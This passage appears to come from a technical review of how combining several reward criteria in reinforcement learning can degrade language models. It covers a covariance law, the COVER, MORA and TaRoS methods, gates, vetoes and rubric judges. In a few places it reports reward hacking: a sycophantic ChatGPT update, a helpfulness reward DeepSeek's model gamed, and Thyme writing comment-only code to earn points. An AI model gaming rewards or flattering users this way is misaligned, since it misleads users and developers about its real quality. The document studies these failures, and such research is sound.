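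OpenAI did not catch the problem in its own tests. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and released it largely on that basis. Such trials measure the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was judging the update partly by the same feedback that the new reward had trained it to win.

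## How training on a sum can make one of its parts worse

When Yuan and colleagues rewarded accuracy, format and length together, the total reward rose while accuracy fell by almost two thirds. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) calls this cross-objective interference, in which training on a combined reward improves some criteria while others get worse. Unlike the interference inside reward models described earlier, it can occur even if every score is accurate. Lu and Jiang derive a condition for when this interference should happen and test the condition on nine models.

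### The covariance law

Suppose the policy gives answer $y$ the probability $p(y)$. Let $r(y)$ be the answer's score on one criterion and $s(y)$ its combined reward. An idealised update multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{\eta s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\, e^{\eta s(y')}}$$

Here η is the size of the step. If η is small, the formula is close to

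$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\big]$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average reward. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and the others become less likely. To find out what happens to the criterion, one multiplies both sides by $r(y)$ and adds up over all answers. The average score then changes by

$$\Delta \bar{r} \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\, r(y)\,(s(y) - \bar{s}) = \eta \,\text{Cov}(r, s)$$

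A small update therefore raises a criterion's average score if that score covaries positively with the combined reward, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. With many prompts, the relevant covariance is the average of the covariances for each prompt.

If the reward is a weighted sum, the covariance for criterion $m$ splits into parts:

$$\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m \text{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{k \neq m} w_k \,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_k)$$

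The first part is never negative, so a small enough update of this kind cannot lower a criterion's score when that criterion is trained alone. Each of the other parts is negative when answers that score well on another criterion tend to score badly on this one.

Suppose the mathematics assistant produces 100 rollouts for one problem, and each criterion is pass or fail with a weight of 1.

| Rollouts | Number | Accuracy | Concision | Clarity | Accuracy + concision | All three |
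|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, clear and wrong | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| None of these | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy averages 0.10, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. No rollout is both correct and short, so the covariance of accuracy with concision is 0 − 0.10 × 0.50 = −0.05. If the reward is accuracy plus concision, accuracy's covariance with it is 0.09 − 0.05 = +0.04, and accuracy rises. Adding clarity to the reward contributes another −0.05, which makes the covariance −0.01, and accuracy falls. With η = 0.1, one update would raise accuracy from 10% to 10.4% without clarity in the reward and lower it to 9.9% with clarity included.

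Since the same 50 rollouts satisfy both clarity and concision, adding clarity has the same effect as doubling the weight of concision.

The sign of the covariance can also change during training. Suppose that only 10 rollouts are short, clear and wrong, and 80 are none of these. Accuracy's covariance with the sum of the three criteria is then 0.09 − 0.01 − 0.01 = +0.07, so accuracy rises at first. A developer who checked only the first few updates would conclude that the three criteria improve together. But a short, clear, wrong answer earns 2 points and a correct one earns 1, so the wrong answers multiply faster. If the updates continue, accuracy peaks at 15% and then falls towards zero. A somewhat larger weight for accuracy would delay the fall, but only a weight above 2 would prevent it.

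Unlike the idealised update, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and caps how far one update can move a probability. The division doesn't change the sign of the covariance for a single prompt, and Lu and Jiang prove that the cap doesn't turn an improvement into a decline as long as it removes a small enough part of the update. The idealised update also assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of each answer separately, which is a more serious simplification. In a real network, all answers to all prompts depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

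### Nine ways of combining criteria

Lu and Jiang compared nine methods to check whether interference is a fault of the plain weighted sum. Five combine the scores, for example with equal weights, with weights that change during training, or by treating some criteria as constraints. The other four compute a separate gradient for each criterion and combine the gradients. The experiments covered six datasets and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but not every combination. All the scores came from fixed rules except those from a toxicity classifier, so noisy judges can't explain the results.

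The main experiments used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with three pass-or-fail criteria of equal initial weight:

- Accuracy requires the final boxed answer to match the reference.
- Clarity requires a boxed answer and visible steps, meaning at least two list items or two words such as "first" and "then".
- Concision requires the answer to be shorter than the average of all training rollouts so far.

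The concision rule is unusually demanding because it compares answers with an average that falls as the policy's answers get shorter. A policy that settled around a constant length would eventually fail the criterion about half the time. The length limits in the previous section's experiments were fixed, so a policy could keep meeting them without shortening its answers further. The results with the concision rule may therefore overstate how much an ordinary length criterion would hurt.

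Lu and Jiang count a run as showing interference if one criterion falls from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range during training, while another criterion improves after that peak. They trained three small models with ten methods each, the nine above and one of their own. Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, 18 of them on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and accuracy was always the criterion that fell. With GRPO's capped updates, it appeared in 21 of 30 runs, 20 of them on the same two models.

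Accuracy can fall from its peak and still end higher than it was before training. The base version of Qwen2.5, which had no instruction training, started at an accuracy of 0.02, so even the runs with interference usually left it far more accurate than before. The instruction-trained version started at 0.48, peaked between 0.53 and 0.58 under nearly every method, and ended between 0.38 and 0.46, so training on the three criteria left it less accurate than before.

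### Accuracy alone and accuracy with company

Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single criterion, so accuracy might have fallen without the other criteria. To check this, Lu and Jiang also trained the base model on each criterion alone, three times each. This is close to the experiment needed to address the dispute over targeted and broad rewards.

| Reward | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Clarity | Average length in tokens |
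|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Concision only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Adding clarity and concision to the reward lowered accuracy by a third. Rewarding accuracy alone had already raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89 and halved the length of the answers, so the clarity criterion mostly rewarded an improvement that happened without it.

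No run combined accuracy with only one of the other criteria, so the table can't show which addition lowered accuracy. Concision is the likelier cause, since the answers were less than a quarter as long as those under the targeted reward, which leaves little room for reasoning. The table also doesn't show that 0.359 is a bad result for answers of 113 tokens. A developer who needed such short answers might accept it, and it's unclear how accurate a policy trained only on accuracy would be if its answers were cut off at that length.

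Other datasets gave similar results. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the reward combined passing the tests with concision. The pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles, Lu and Jiang rewarded concision, coverage and faithfulness. Coverage is roughly the share of the words in a reference summary that appear in the model's summary, and faithfulness is the share of the words in the model's summary that appear in the reference. The summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054, and faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794. A summary of a few words can be faithful in this sense and still be useless. Neither task includes a comparison with training on a single criterion, so part of each fall may have other causes.

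### Models that improved on everything

On Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model of similar size, eight of the ten methods improved all three criteria. Of the other two, one never learned the task and the other, the plain weighted sum, showed interference. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference. Under the same criteria, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.31 to 0.80, while Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 0.67 and then fell to 0.51. Two 8-billion-parameter models from Meta and Mistral ended well below their starting accuracy. Each of these results comes from a single run.

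Lu and Jiang explain the difference with a condition from optimisation theory, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If $V$ is the average combined reward and $V^*$ the highest value it could have, the condition is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \nabla V \rVert^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

for some positive μ. The left side measures the steepness of the reward at the current parameters, and the bracket on the right is the distance from the best possible reward. The condition therefore rules out flat regions far from the optimum, where training would stall. A policy in such a region might have learned to be short and clear, and then receive almost no push towards answers that are also correct.

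Lu and Jiang prove that their lower bound for μ is large if the policy already gives the best answer a high probability, if that answer has a high combined reward, and if its tokens' contributions to the gradient reinforce each other. The bound depends on the answer's probability $p$ through the odds $p/(1-p)$, which are about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% and 1 when $p$ is 50%. By this reasoning, Qwen3 may improve on every criterion because it already gives correct, short and clear answers fairly often.

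The theorem supports this only weakly. It concerns the probability of one exact answer, and any particular answer of several hundred tokens is extremely unlikely. For answers that long, the bound is probably negative, and a negative bound guarantees nothing. Computing its terms for a modern language model takes too much computation, so Lu and Jiang present the theorem mainly as a framework for explanation. They also point out that even a large μ would only ensure that the total converges, and the total can rise while one criterion falls.

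A simpler explanation, at least for the larger models, is answer length. Qwen3-8B's answers shortened from about 1,900 tokens to about 650, while the models that lost accuracy ended with answers of about 100 tokens. When the plain weighted sum did hurt Qwen3-1.7B, that model's answers had shrunk to about 210 tokens. Perhaps Qwen3 models usually stop shortening their answers before their reasoning suffers, but this doesn't explain why they stop.

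### Declines that the law fails to predict

If the law described training accurately, scores on criteria with a positive covariance should rise. The table compares this prediction with the results of training with equal weights. Helpfulness in these experiments is measured only by word count, and the score stops rising at 150 words on the instruction-following task and at 120 on the safety task.

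| Task and criterion | Average covariance | Prompts with negative covariance | Change from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, accuracy | +0.0144 | 0% | +0.77 |
| Programming, pass rate | +0.0081 | 0% | −0.14 |
| Summaries, coverage | +0.0004 | 2% | −0.19 |
| Instruction following, helpfulness | +0.0003 | 42% | −0.04 |
| Safety, helpfulness | −0.0001 | 29% | +0.33 |

The sign of the average covariance correctly predicts the outcome only for school mathematics. Three of the other values are close enough to zero to be excusable, but the programming result is a clear failure. Lu and Jiang put more emphasis on the share of prompts with a negative covariance. This share was highest for helpfulness in the instruction-following task, where only helpfulness and concision declined. But it was also large for helpfulness in the safety task, where helpfulness rose considerably. On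 MATH-500, fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for any criterion, so the share did not predict that accuracy would fall from its peak.

According to Lu and Jiang, these mismatches arise because the law describes only a single, local update. That can't be the whole explanation, because the covariances in the table are averages over the entire training run. If every update had followed the law, the small gains would have added up to an improvement. Either the updates were too large for the approximation, or the real network differs from the idealised policy in some important way. One possible explanation is that Lu and Jiang measured the covariance on training problems and performance on test problems. A policy that learns to solve a training problem in few words may transfer the brevity to new problems more easily than the solution. This conjecture would explain why the pass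 rate fell even though correct programs received higher rewards.

The law may still be useful for judging how fast a criterion is improving. In school mathematics, accuracy's covariance averaged 0.057 while accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90, and 0.009 after accuracy levelled off.

### Conflicting gradients

A more common explanation of interference uses gradients instead of covariances. If the gradients of two criteria point in opposing directions, a step along their weighted sum may improve one criterion and worsen the other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, argue that a weighted loss then has to favour some objectives over others, however carefully a developer tunes the weights.

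Chen and colleagues' method trains directly on preference pairs, with a separate loss for each objective and no reward model. It starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and shifts it towards helping the objective that would benefit least. In a large network this correction can overshoot and favour an objective the user cares little about, so they cap each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it. They prove that the method converges to a point from which no small step would improve every objective. In tests on summarization and safety with three model families, it achieved better trade-offs than earlier methods.

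However, Lu and Jiang found interference without much conflict between gradients. On three models, the gradients of the criteria mostly pointed in slightly similar directions and became nearly perpendicular as training went on. One of their nine methods, MGDA, is designed to find updates that harm no criterion, but when it was used on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak, more than with any other method. Correcting gradients may still help with helpfulness and safety, which often conflict in the preference data, but it evidently doesn't prevent a brevity criterion from reducing accuracy.

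### COVER: raising the weight of a criterion that falls behind

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, monitors the covariance and intervenes before it becomes negative. After each batch, it computes the covariance between a criterion's score and the factor by which training actually reinforces each rollout. It keeps a running average $\bar{c}_m$ of this number and compares it with a target $c_m^*$. If the average is below the target, COVER raises the criterion's weight:

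$$\log w_m \leftarrow \log w_m + \eta_w \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)$$

where $\eta_w$ sets how quickly the weight rises. COVER never lowers a weight, although a criterion's share of the total falls when another criterion's weight goes up. The next table gives results for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500 with different targets for accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Length in tokens |
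|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 116 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 0.352 | 0.158 | 108 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 189 |

Accuracy's covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16. Targets inside that range made almost no difference. With targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step. At these targets, COVER mostly just keeps shifting weight to accuracy, and a fixed schedule might do as well. The best setting gave accuracy three quarters of the weight and recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by adding the two other criteria. AMRP, the adaptive method from the previous section, also moved most of the weight to accuracy.

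On the instruction-following task, Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights set to COVER's average weights over training. COVER scored higher on instruction following (0.714 versus 0.676) and concision (0.890 versus 0.863), but lower on helpfulness (0.729 versus 0.764). This might mean that the timing of the weight changes matters, as Lu and Jiang suggest, but it could also be another trade-off.

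COVER worked best against slow declines. On the programming task, it limited the fall in the pass rate to 0.090 instead of 0.141, while concision dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. It did not prevent the decline in the summaries, where coverage fell by nearly half within ten steps, before the weight had changed much. When the criteria improved together without it, as in school mathematics, COVER did little harm. Accuracy ended at 0.830 with COVER and 0.848 without it.

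The right target also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, final accuracy under equal weights averaged 0.299 and varied widely between runs. A target of 0.10, which had no effect on the smaller model, raised the average to 0.449 and made the runs much more consistent, while a target of 0.20 gave an average of 0.276. A developer would therefore have to find the target by trial and error, as with the weights.

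### A third reward for generated video

Interference also occurs outside language models. In *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Wan2.1, which generates short videos from text descriptions, using a version of GRPO that sums its rewards. They compared training on two rewards with training on three. VideoAlign, a learned scoring model, scored the videos for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text, and a separate model scored how attractive they looked. Higher is better in every column.

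| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Agreement with text | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.448 | 0.291 | −1.914 | 5.224 |
| Two rewards, summed | 3.493 | 0.297 | −1.409 | 5.233 |
| Three rewards, summed | 3.412 | 0.302 | −1.172 | 5.246 |
| Two rewards, adaptive weights | 3.499 | 0.317 | −1.312 | 5.261 |
| Three rewards, adaptive weights | 3.501 | 0.309 | −0.711 | 5.252 |

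The third reward improved motion and agreement with the text but lowered visual quality below its starting level. Li and colleagues explain that flicker and camera shake, for example, can increase the motion score while making the picture worse. But the decline is small, and the videos scored slightly higher for attractiveness on the separate model, so it may not reflect a visible loss.

Their remedy, TaRoS, recomputes the weights for each group of videos. A reward gets more weight if the group already scores reasonably well on it and if its scores still differ between videos. With these weights, training on three rewards improved every measure over the untrained model. But adding the third reward still slightly lowered motion quality and attractiveness compared with using TaRoS on two. In this case, better weighting reduced the harm from the extra reward and shifted it to other qualities.

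### What DeepSeek paid for consistent language

DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in one language is an early example from a widely used model. DeepSeek added it because its earlier model mixed English and Chinese. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* reported that even this targeted criterion slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because the reward made the reasoning easier to read. The evidence came from a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept that model's language consistency stable during training, whereas consistency gradually deteriorated without it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but programming scores were slightly lower with the reward.

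Later work suggests that the loss of performance depends on how developers design the reward and train models with it. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) cites Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral, which became much more consistent with minimal loss of performance when trained with a language reward and a small amount of multilingual data. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), models trained in one language and rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language did so in 94.9% of rollouts. They were still less accurate than models rewarded for reasoning in English, but the gap was smaller than in earlier studies without such sustained training.

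DeepSeek also found that when it trained a model with a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. It therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training. The decline involved reward hacking as well as interference, because the helpfulness scores were flawed.

Limiting the length of answers can hurt performance in large models too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a reward model that constrained answer length held back a later model's published results, and that performance improved further when DeepSeek removed the constraint.

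### Prompts that call for only one quality

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that helpfulness and safety conflict in training because most prompts call for only one of them. If a refusal is the only safe response to a request, no method of combining scores will produce a response that is both safe and very helpful.

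They first sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt. On prompts meant to test safety, over 30% of the answers received the lowest of five helpfulness scores, and sampling more answers did not improve the distribution. They take this as evidence that the prompt limits the achievable reward. But drawing more answers from an unchanged model should not change the distribution of scores, whatever causes the conflict, so this result is weak evidence of the cause.

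They trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a reward model. When they trained for one quality after the other, the policy gave harmless answers at least 97.5% of the time, but its answers won only 34 to 46% of helpfulness comparisons, down from 50% before training. Choosing the pairs from more sampled answers did not reliably help.

Huang and colleagues therefore change the prompts. Their method, MORA, has four steps:

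1. It finds prompts on which the policy's answers score low on one quality, such as helpfulness.
2. A language model merges each of these with a request that calls for the missing quality, producing several new prompts.
3. The policy answers every new prompt several times. MORA keeps prompts that elicit both safe and unsafe answers, and selects the one with the largest gap in helpfulness between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe one.
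4. DPO then trains the policy to prefer that safe answer to that unsafe one.

In one test, the researchers trained a Llama 3 model on safety and helpfulness data together. The table compares MORA with ordinary DPO and RSDPO-W, the rival method with the best average.

| Training | Harmless answers | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.2% | 71.1% |
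| RSDPO-W | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA did better on both measures. A further experiment added up to 5,000 of the new prompts to a fixed set of safety data. The share of helpfulness comparisons won gradually rose to 73%, while at least 97% of answers remained harmless. But the added prompts increased the amount of training data as well as its variety. A comparison with 5,000 additional ordinary prompts would show how much of the gain comes from merging the requests.

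The covariance law suggests why new prompts might help, even though DPO doesn't train on a summed reward. On a prompt that calls for refusal, the safe answers are mostly unhelpful, so helpfulness and safety have a negative covariance. On a prompt that mixes a risky request with a legitimate one, a good answer can decline the first and fulfil the second, so the covariance can be positive. The law averages the covariance over prompts, so a developer could change the sign of that average by changing the prompts, without changing the criteria or their weights.

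However, prompts can't be the only cause of interference. A mathematics problem usually allows an answer that is correct, clear and reasonably short. Lu and Jiang used the same problems and the same three criteria for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and most methods lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy but improved Qwen3 on all three criteria.

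## Combining criteria by gates, priorities or judgement

With a weighted sum, a policy can make up for failing one criterion by doing well on others. Adaptive weights change how well it must do on the others but still allow this trade-off. Other ways of combining scores keep several criteria in the reward while limiting or preventing the trade-off.

### Five alternatives to a sum

A gate pays for the secondary criteria only if the answer meets the main one. If $r_1$ is the accuracy score, which is 0 or 1, a simple gate is

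$$R = r_1 \Big(1 + \sum_{k \ge 2} w_k r_k\Big)$$

A veto pays only if the answer passes every criterion:

$$R = \prod_k \mathbf{1}[r_k \ge \tau_k]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the score reaches the pass mark $\tau_k$, and 0 otherwise.

A constraint sets a minimum for the policy's average score on a secondary criterion. Training maximises average accuracy subject to that minimum, usually through the reward

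$$R = r_1 + \sum_{k \ge 2} \lambda_k r_k$$

The algorithm raises $\lambda_k$ while the average is below the minimum and lowers it, eventually to zero, once the average exceeds the minimum. A policy whose answers are already brief enough then gets no extra reward for making them briefer.

A strict priority compares two answers on the most important criterion and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Answer $y$ ranks above $y'$ if

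$$r_1(y) > r_1(y') \quad \text{or} \quad r_1(y) = r_1(y') \text{ and } r_2(y) > r_2(y')$$

Finally, a judge can read the whole rubric and give one score, $R = f(x, y, c_1, \dots, c_K)$, without any formula for combining the criteria.

The table applies the first four rules to two rollouts of the mathematics assistant. Rollout A is correct and clear but long, and scores 1 for accuracy, 0.8 for clarity, 0.2 for concision and 1 for format. Rollout C is wrong but clear and short, and scores 0, 1, 1 and 1 on the same criteria.

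| Rule | A (correct, long) | C (wrong, short) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, all weights 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gate on accuracy, other weights 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Veto, all pass marks 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Constraint, all minimums met | 1 | 0 |
| Constraint, λ = 1.25 for concision | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Priority, accuracy first | ranks higher | ranks lower |

The veto rejects A for its length, so the policy can't learn from this pair that correct answers are better. The constraint is still a weighted sum at any moment, and if the policy's answers stay too long, λ eventually rises enough for a wrong answer to score as high as a correct one. Lu and Jiang included constraint methods in their comparison, and nearly every method showed interference on two small models.

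### Why a gate differs from a small weight

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses the option of instead keeping the sum and giving the secondary criteria small weights. But in a group without a correct answer, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the effect of making a weight small, so short wrong answers still become more likely relative to long ones. Under a gate, every answer in such a group gets a reward of 0 and the group has no effect. In the paper's mathematical model, a secondary reward with a fifth of the main weight can lead to either of two final behaviours, depending on the policy's initial probabilities.

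*H²R* (2026), a method for training on mathematics, gives a correct solution a reward between 0.6 and 1, depending on its intermediate steps, and gives a wrong solution no reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 45.65% with this gate, 41.30% with a softer gate and 39.13% without one. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the gate's lead may be two or three problems. The share of wrong solutions with high scores for their steps differed more clearly. It was 0% with the gate, 18.7% with the softer gate and 34.2% without one.

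The benefit of a gate may appear only late in training. *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) rewards mathematical solutions partly for their strategy, as scored by a learned model. Without a gate on correctness, accuracy peaked in the second pass through the data and fell in the third. The gate prevented this decline and helped most on the hardest problems, though it added only about one point on average.

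If the main score is graded rather than pass/fail, a gate needs a threshold, which can make results worse. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared two ways of discouraging long answers. One multiplies the quality score by a factor that falls with length. The other subtracts a penalty, but only from answers whose quality exceeds a threshold. Multiplying shortened the answers and matched ordinary GRPO on quality, while the versions with thresholds scored lower and produced overly short answers.

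The paper attributes this to instability caused by the hard threshold, but another reason may be that subtracting a penalty can rank a worse answer above a better one. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the factor is 0.8, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.2. An answer with a quality of 0.55 drops to 0.35, while an equally long answer with a quality of 0.49 is below the threshold and keeps its score. Multiplying both by 0.8 instead gives 0.44 and 0.39, which keeps the better answer ahead.

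### A search agent with and without a gate

Verma's *What Broke & Why* gives the most detailed account of a summed reward that failed and the gate that replaced it. The paper describes a search agent with 4 billion parameters, whose main score, F1, measures how much the words of its answer overlap with those of the reference answer. The reward added a bonus for answers grounded in the retrieved text and subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

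With a plain sum, the training score rose to about 0.50 by step 1,000, but the share of held-out questions the agent answered exactly right fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The agent was making about one query per question and still had a grounding score of about 88%. Around step 1,302, training collapsed, with answers running into the length limit. After Verma doubled the limit, training collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit was not the underlying cause.

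Verma then gated the other scores. If $b$ is the grounding bonus minus the penalties, the new reward is

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\, b$$

The factor in front of $b$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The advantage of this smooth gate over a hard one is that partly correct answers still get some reward. Verma prefers it for a different reason, that it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO only differentiates the probability of the answer. Verma doesn't discuss that the gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is completely wrong, so such an answer is penalized no more after twenty searches than after one.

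Verma tested the design by changing or removing parts of it. Clip-Cov, in the fourth row, keeps the policy from settling on one way of answering too early.

| Change to the gated reward | State of the run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| F1 only | Stopped around step 600 | Collapsed, with excessive searching |
| Plain sum, no gate | Complete | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Constant factor instead of the gate | Complete | "Worst" of the first four changes |
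| No Clip-Cov | Complete | Erratic, and worse on multi-step questions |
| No grounding bonus | Ran out of memory around step 618 | Grounding seemed essential |
| No penalty for searches | Paused around step 250 | No conclusion |
| No penalty for repeated queries | Not yet run | None |

The first row is evidence against the strong form of the argument for targeted rewards. Training collapsed with a reward for correctness alone, but not with the gated five-part reward under the same conditions. Verma attributes this to the other scores, which still distinguish the rollouts in a group when they no longer differ in F1, so the policy keeps learning. But removing those scores also removed the penalty for searching, and the excessive searching may itself have caused the collapse. Completing the unfinished runs would have helped separate these explanations.

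The third row is relevant to the choice between a gate and smaller weights. If the constant multiplies $b$, that version is a sum with smaller weights for everything except F1. Its poor result would then support Verma's view that reweighting doesn't fix the problem. Oddly, though, Verma ranks it below a run that collapsed.

The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't found out why. That gap is larger than the fall in accuracy under the plain sum. Comparisons within one evaluation are more reliable, but the ablation table reports outcomes only in words, without scores.

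### Extra rewards for correct answers only

A gate still leaves open which extra criteria are worth paying for. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Thyme*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that can write code to crop, rotate or sharpen an image before answering a question about it. Their reward was

$$R = r_{\text{correct}}\,(1 + 0.5\, r_{\text{extra}}) + 0.5\, r_{\text{format}}$$

The three extra scores tested were a consistency score, which checked whether the answer followed from the reasoning, a process score, which rated the quality of the reasoning, and a code score, which was the share of code blocks that ran successfully. The average in the table covers seven test scores, including the one for hallucination, and higher is better throughout.

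| Reward | Average | Hallucination test |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format | 63.59 | 58.20 |
| With consistency | 65.68 | 56.66 |
| With process quality | 62.91 | 55.63 |
| With working code | 64.54 | 52.18 |

Rewarding consistency raised the average score, while rewarding process quality lowered it. Zhang and colleagues say that the code reward brought no gain, although the average rose by about a point. With that reward, the hallucination score fell by six points and the other six scores rose. All three added rewards lowered the hallucination score, so even a gated criterion can worsen performance on another measure.

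The gate also didn't prevent reward hacking among correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the process score was subjective and easy to exploit, and that the code reward led the model to write code for trivial additions or code blocks containing only comments. They gated every extra reward, so their comparison shows which extra rewards were useful but not whether gating them helped.

### A veto on smart-home commands

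A veto suits criteria that are all necessary. In *Trust Your Memory*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smart-home assistant that turns a request and the household's stored preferences into a command. A command for the wrong room is useless even if it is well phrased. Three model-judged scores, each 0 or 1, covered the key details, the structure of the command, and whether the assistant rightly declined to store or use a memory. The reward was the product of the three scores, so a zero on any of them made the reward zero.

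Guo and colleagues added a gate and a small bonus. The assistant first labels the type of task, and a wrong label sets the whole reward to zero. A correct label adds up to 0.3, depending on the model's confidence in it, and the product of the three checks adds up to another 0.7. Under this formula, a correctly labelled command for the wrong room can still receive almost 0.3, although Guo and colleagues write that any single violation reduces the reward to zero.

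When they replaced the product with a sum, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model changed as follows:

| Type of request | Test cases | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory not needed | 53 | 52.83% | 50.94% |
| Using a stored memory | 220 | 58.64% | 50.00% |
| Changing a stored memory | 116 | 72.41% | 74.14% |
| All | 389 | 61.95% | 57.33% |

The overall loss of 4.62 points amounts to 18 commands, so part of it could be chance. Nearly all of it came from requests that use a stored memory, where nearly correct commands are probably most common. The sum could also reach 3 while the product could only reach 1, so the confidence bonus mattered less under the sum. But removing that bonus from the original reward lowered performance by only about one point, so the bonus's smaller role probably explains little of the loss.

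The three checks also did better than a single criterion. The same model reached only 51.43% with a method that rewarded exact matches with the reference. This is some evidence for using several criteria, although exact matching is a poor measure for commands that can be phrased in many ways. The separate checks make the judgement more precise, but failing any one of them vetoes the reward. Apart from the bonus, the policy therefore learns only whether it passed all of them.

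### Telling a reward model what comes first

A developer can also state the priority in words. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to read a principle along with a group of answers, then score and rank the answers by that principle. Given a principle that put accuracy above style and length, the model was right 84.4% of the time on the hard part of RM-Bench, which compares correct, concise answers with wrong answers that are more detailed and better formatted. Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from, scored 74.4% with the same principle, so the ten-point gain comes from the training rather than from stating the priority.

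A separate experiment tested the effect of priority by changing only the principle. The reward model scored 82.5% when the principle mentioned only accuracy, 81.6% when length mattered only between equally correct answers, and notably lower when accuracy and length had equal importance. The second criterion therefore did little harm when it was clearly subordinate. The test couldn't have shown any benefit from including length, though, because the longer answer in each pair was wrong.

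Yu and colleagues also found that naming several goals without saying how to weigh them could do worse than the principle "Good responses are preferred." The best principles included rules for resolving conflicts between goals, such as that a correct, concise answer always beats a wrong, detailed one. They later trained a policy with a safety principle that ranked its goals, but didn't compare it with the same goals unranked, so the evidence for priorities is about how a reward model ranks answers, not what a policy learns.

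### One verdict on the whole rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared scoring each rubric item separately with giving one overall rating. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric of about seven or eight items. In one version, a judge checked every item and the reward was a weighted average, with weights of 1 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common mistakes. In the other, the judge read all the items and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating gave the strongest results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues note that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle".

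The rubric still improved results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where training with a judge that rated answers against a rubric gave 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for a judge without one. A generic list used for every question (correct, complete, concise, helpful) also did worse than rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues explain that the generic list missed what each question required and the common ways of getting it wrong.

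They also varied what the rubrics contained. Rubrics with only the essential items gave a score of 34.9% and the full rubrics 37.2%, which supports using more criteria. Removing the labels that marked items as essential or optional raised the score to 38.8%, so stating priorities didn't help here. These differences are small for a test of 1,000 questions. HealthBench also scores answers against long rubrics of its own, so it favours policies that have learned to cover many points.

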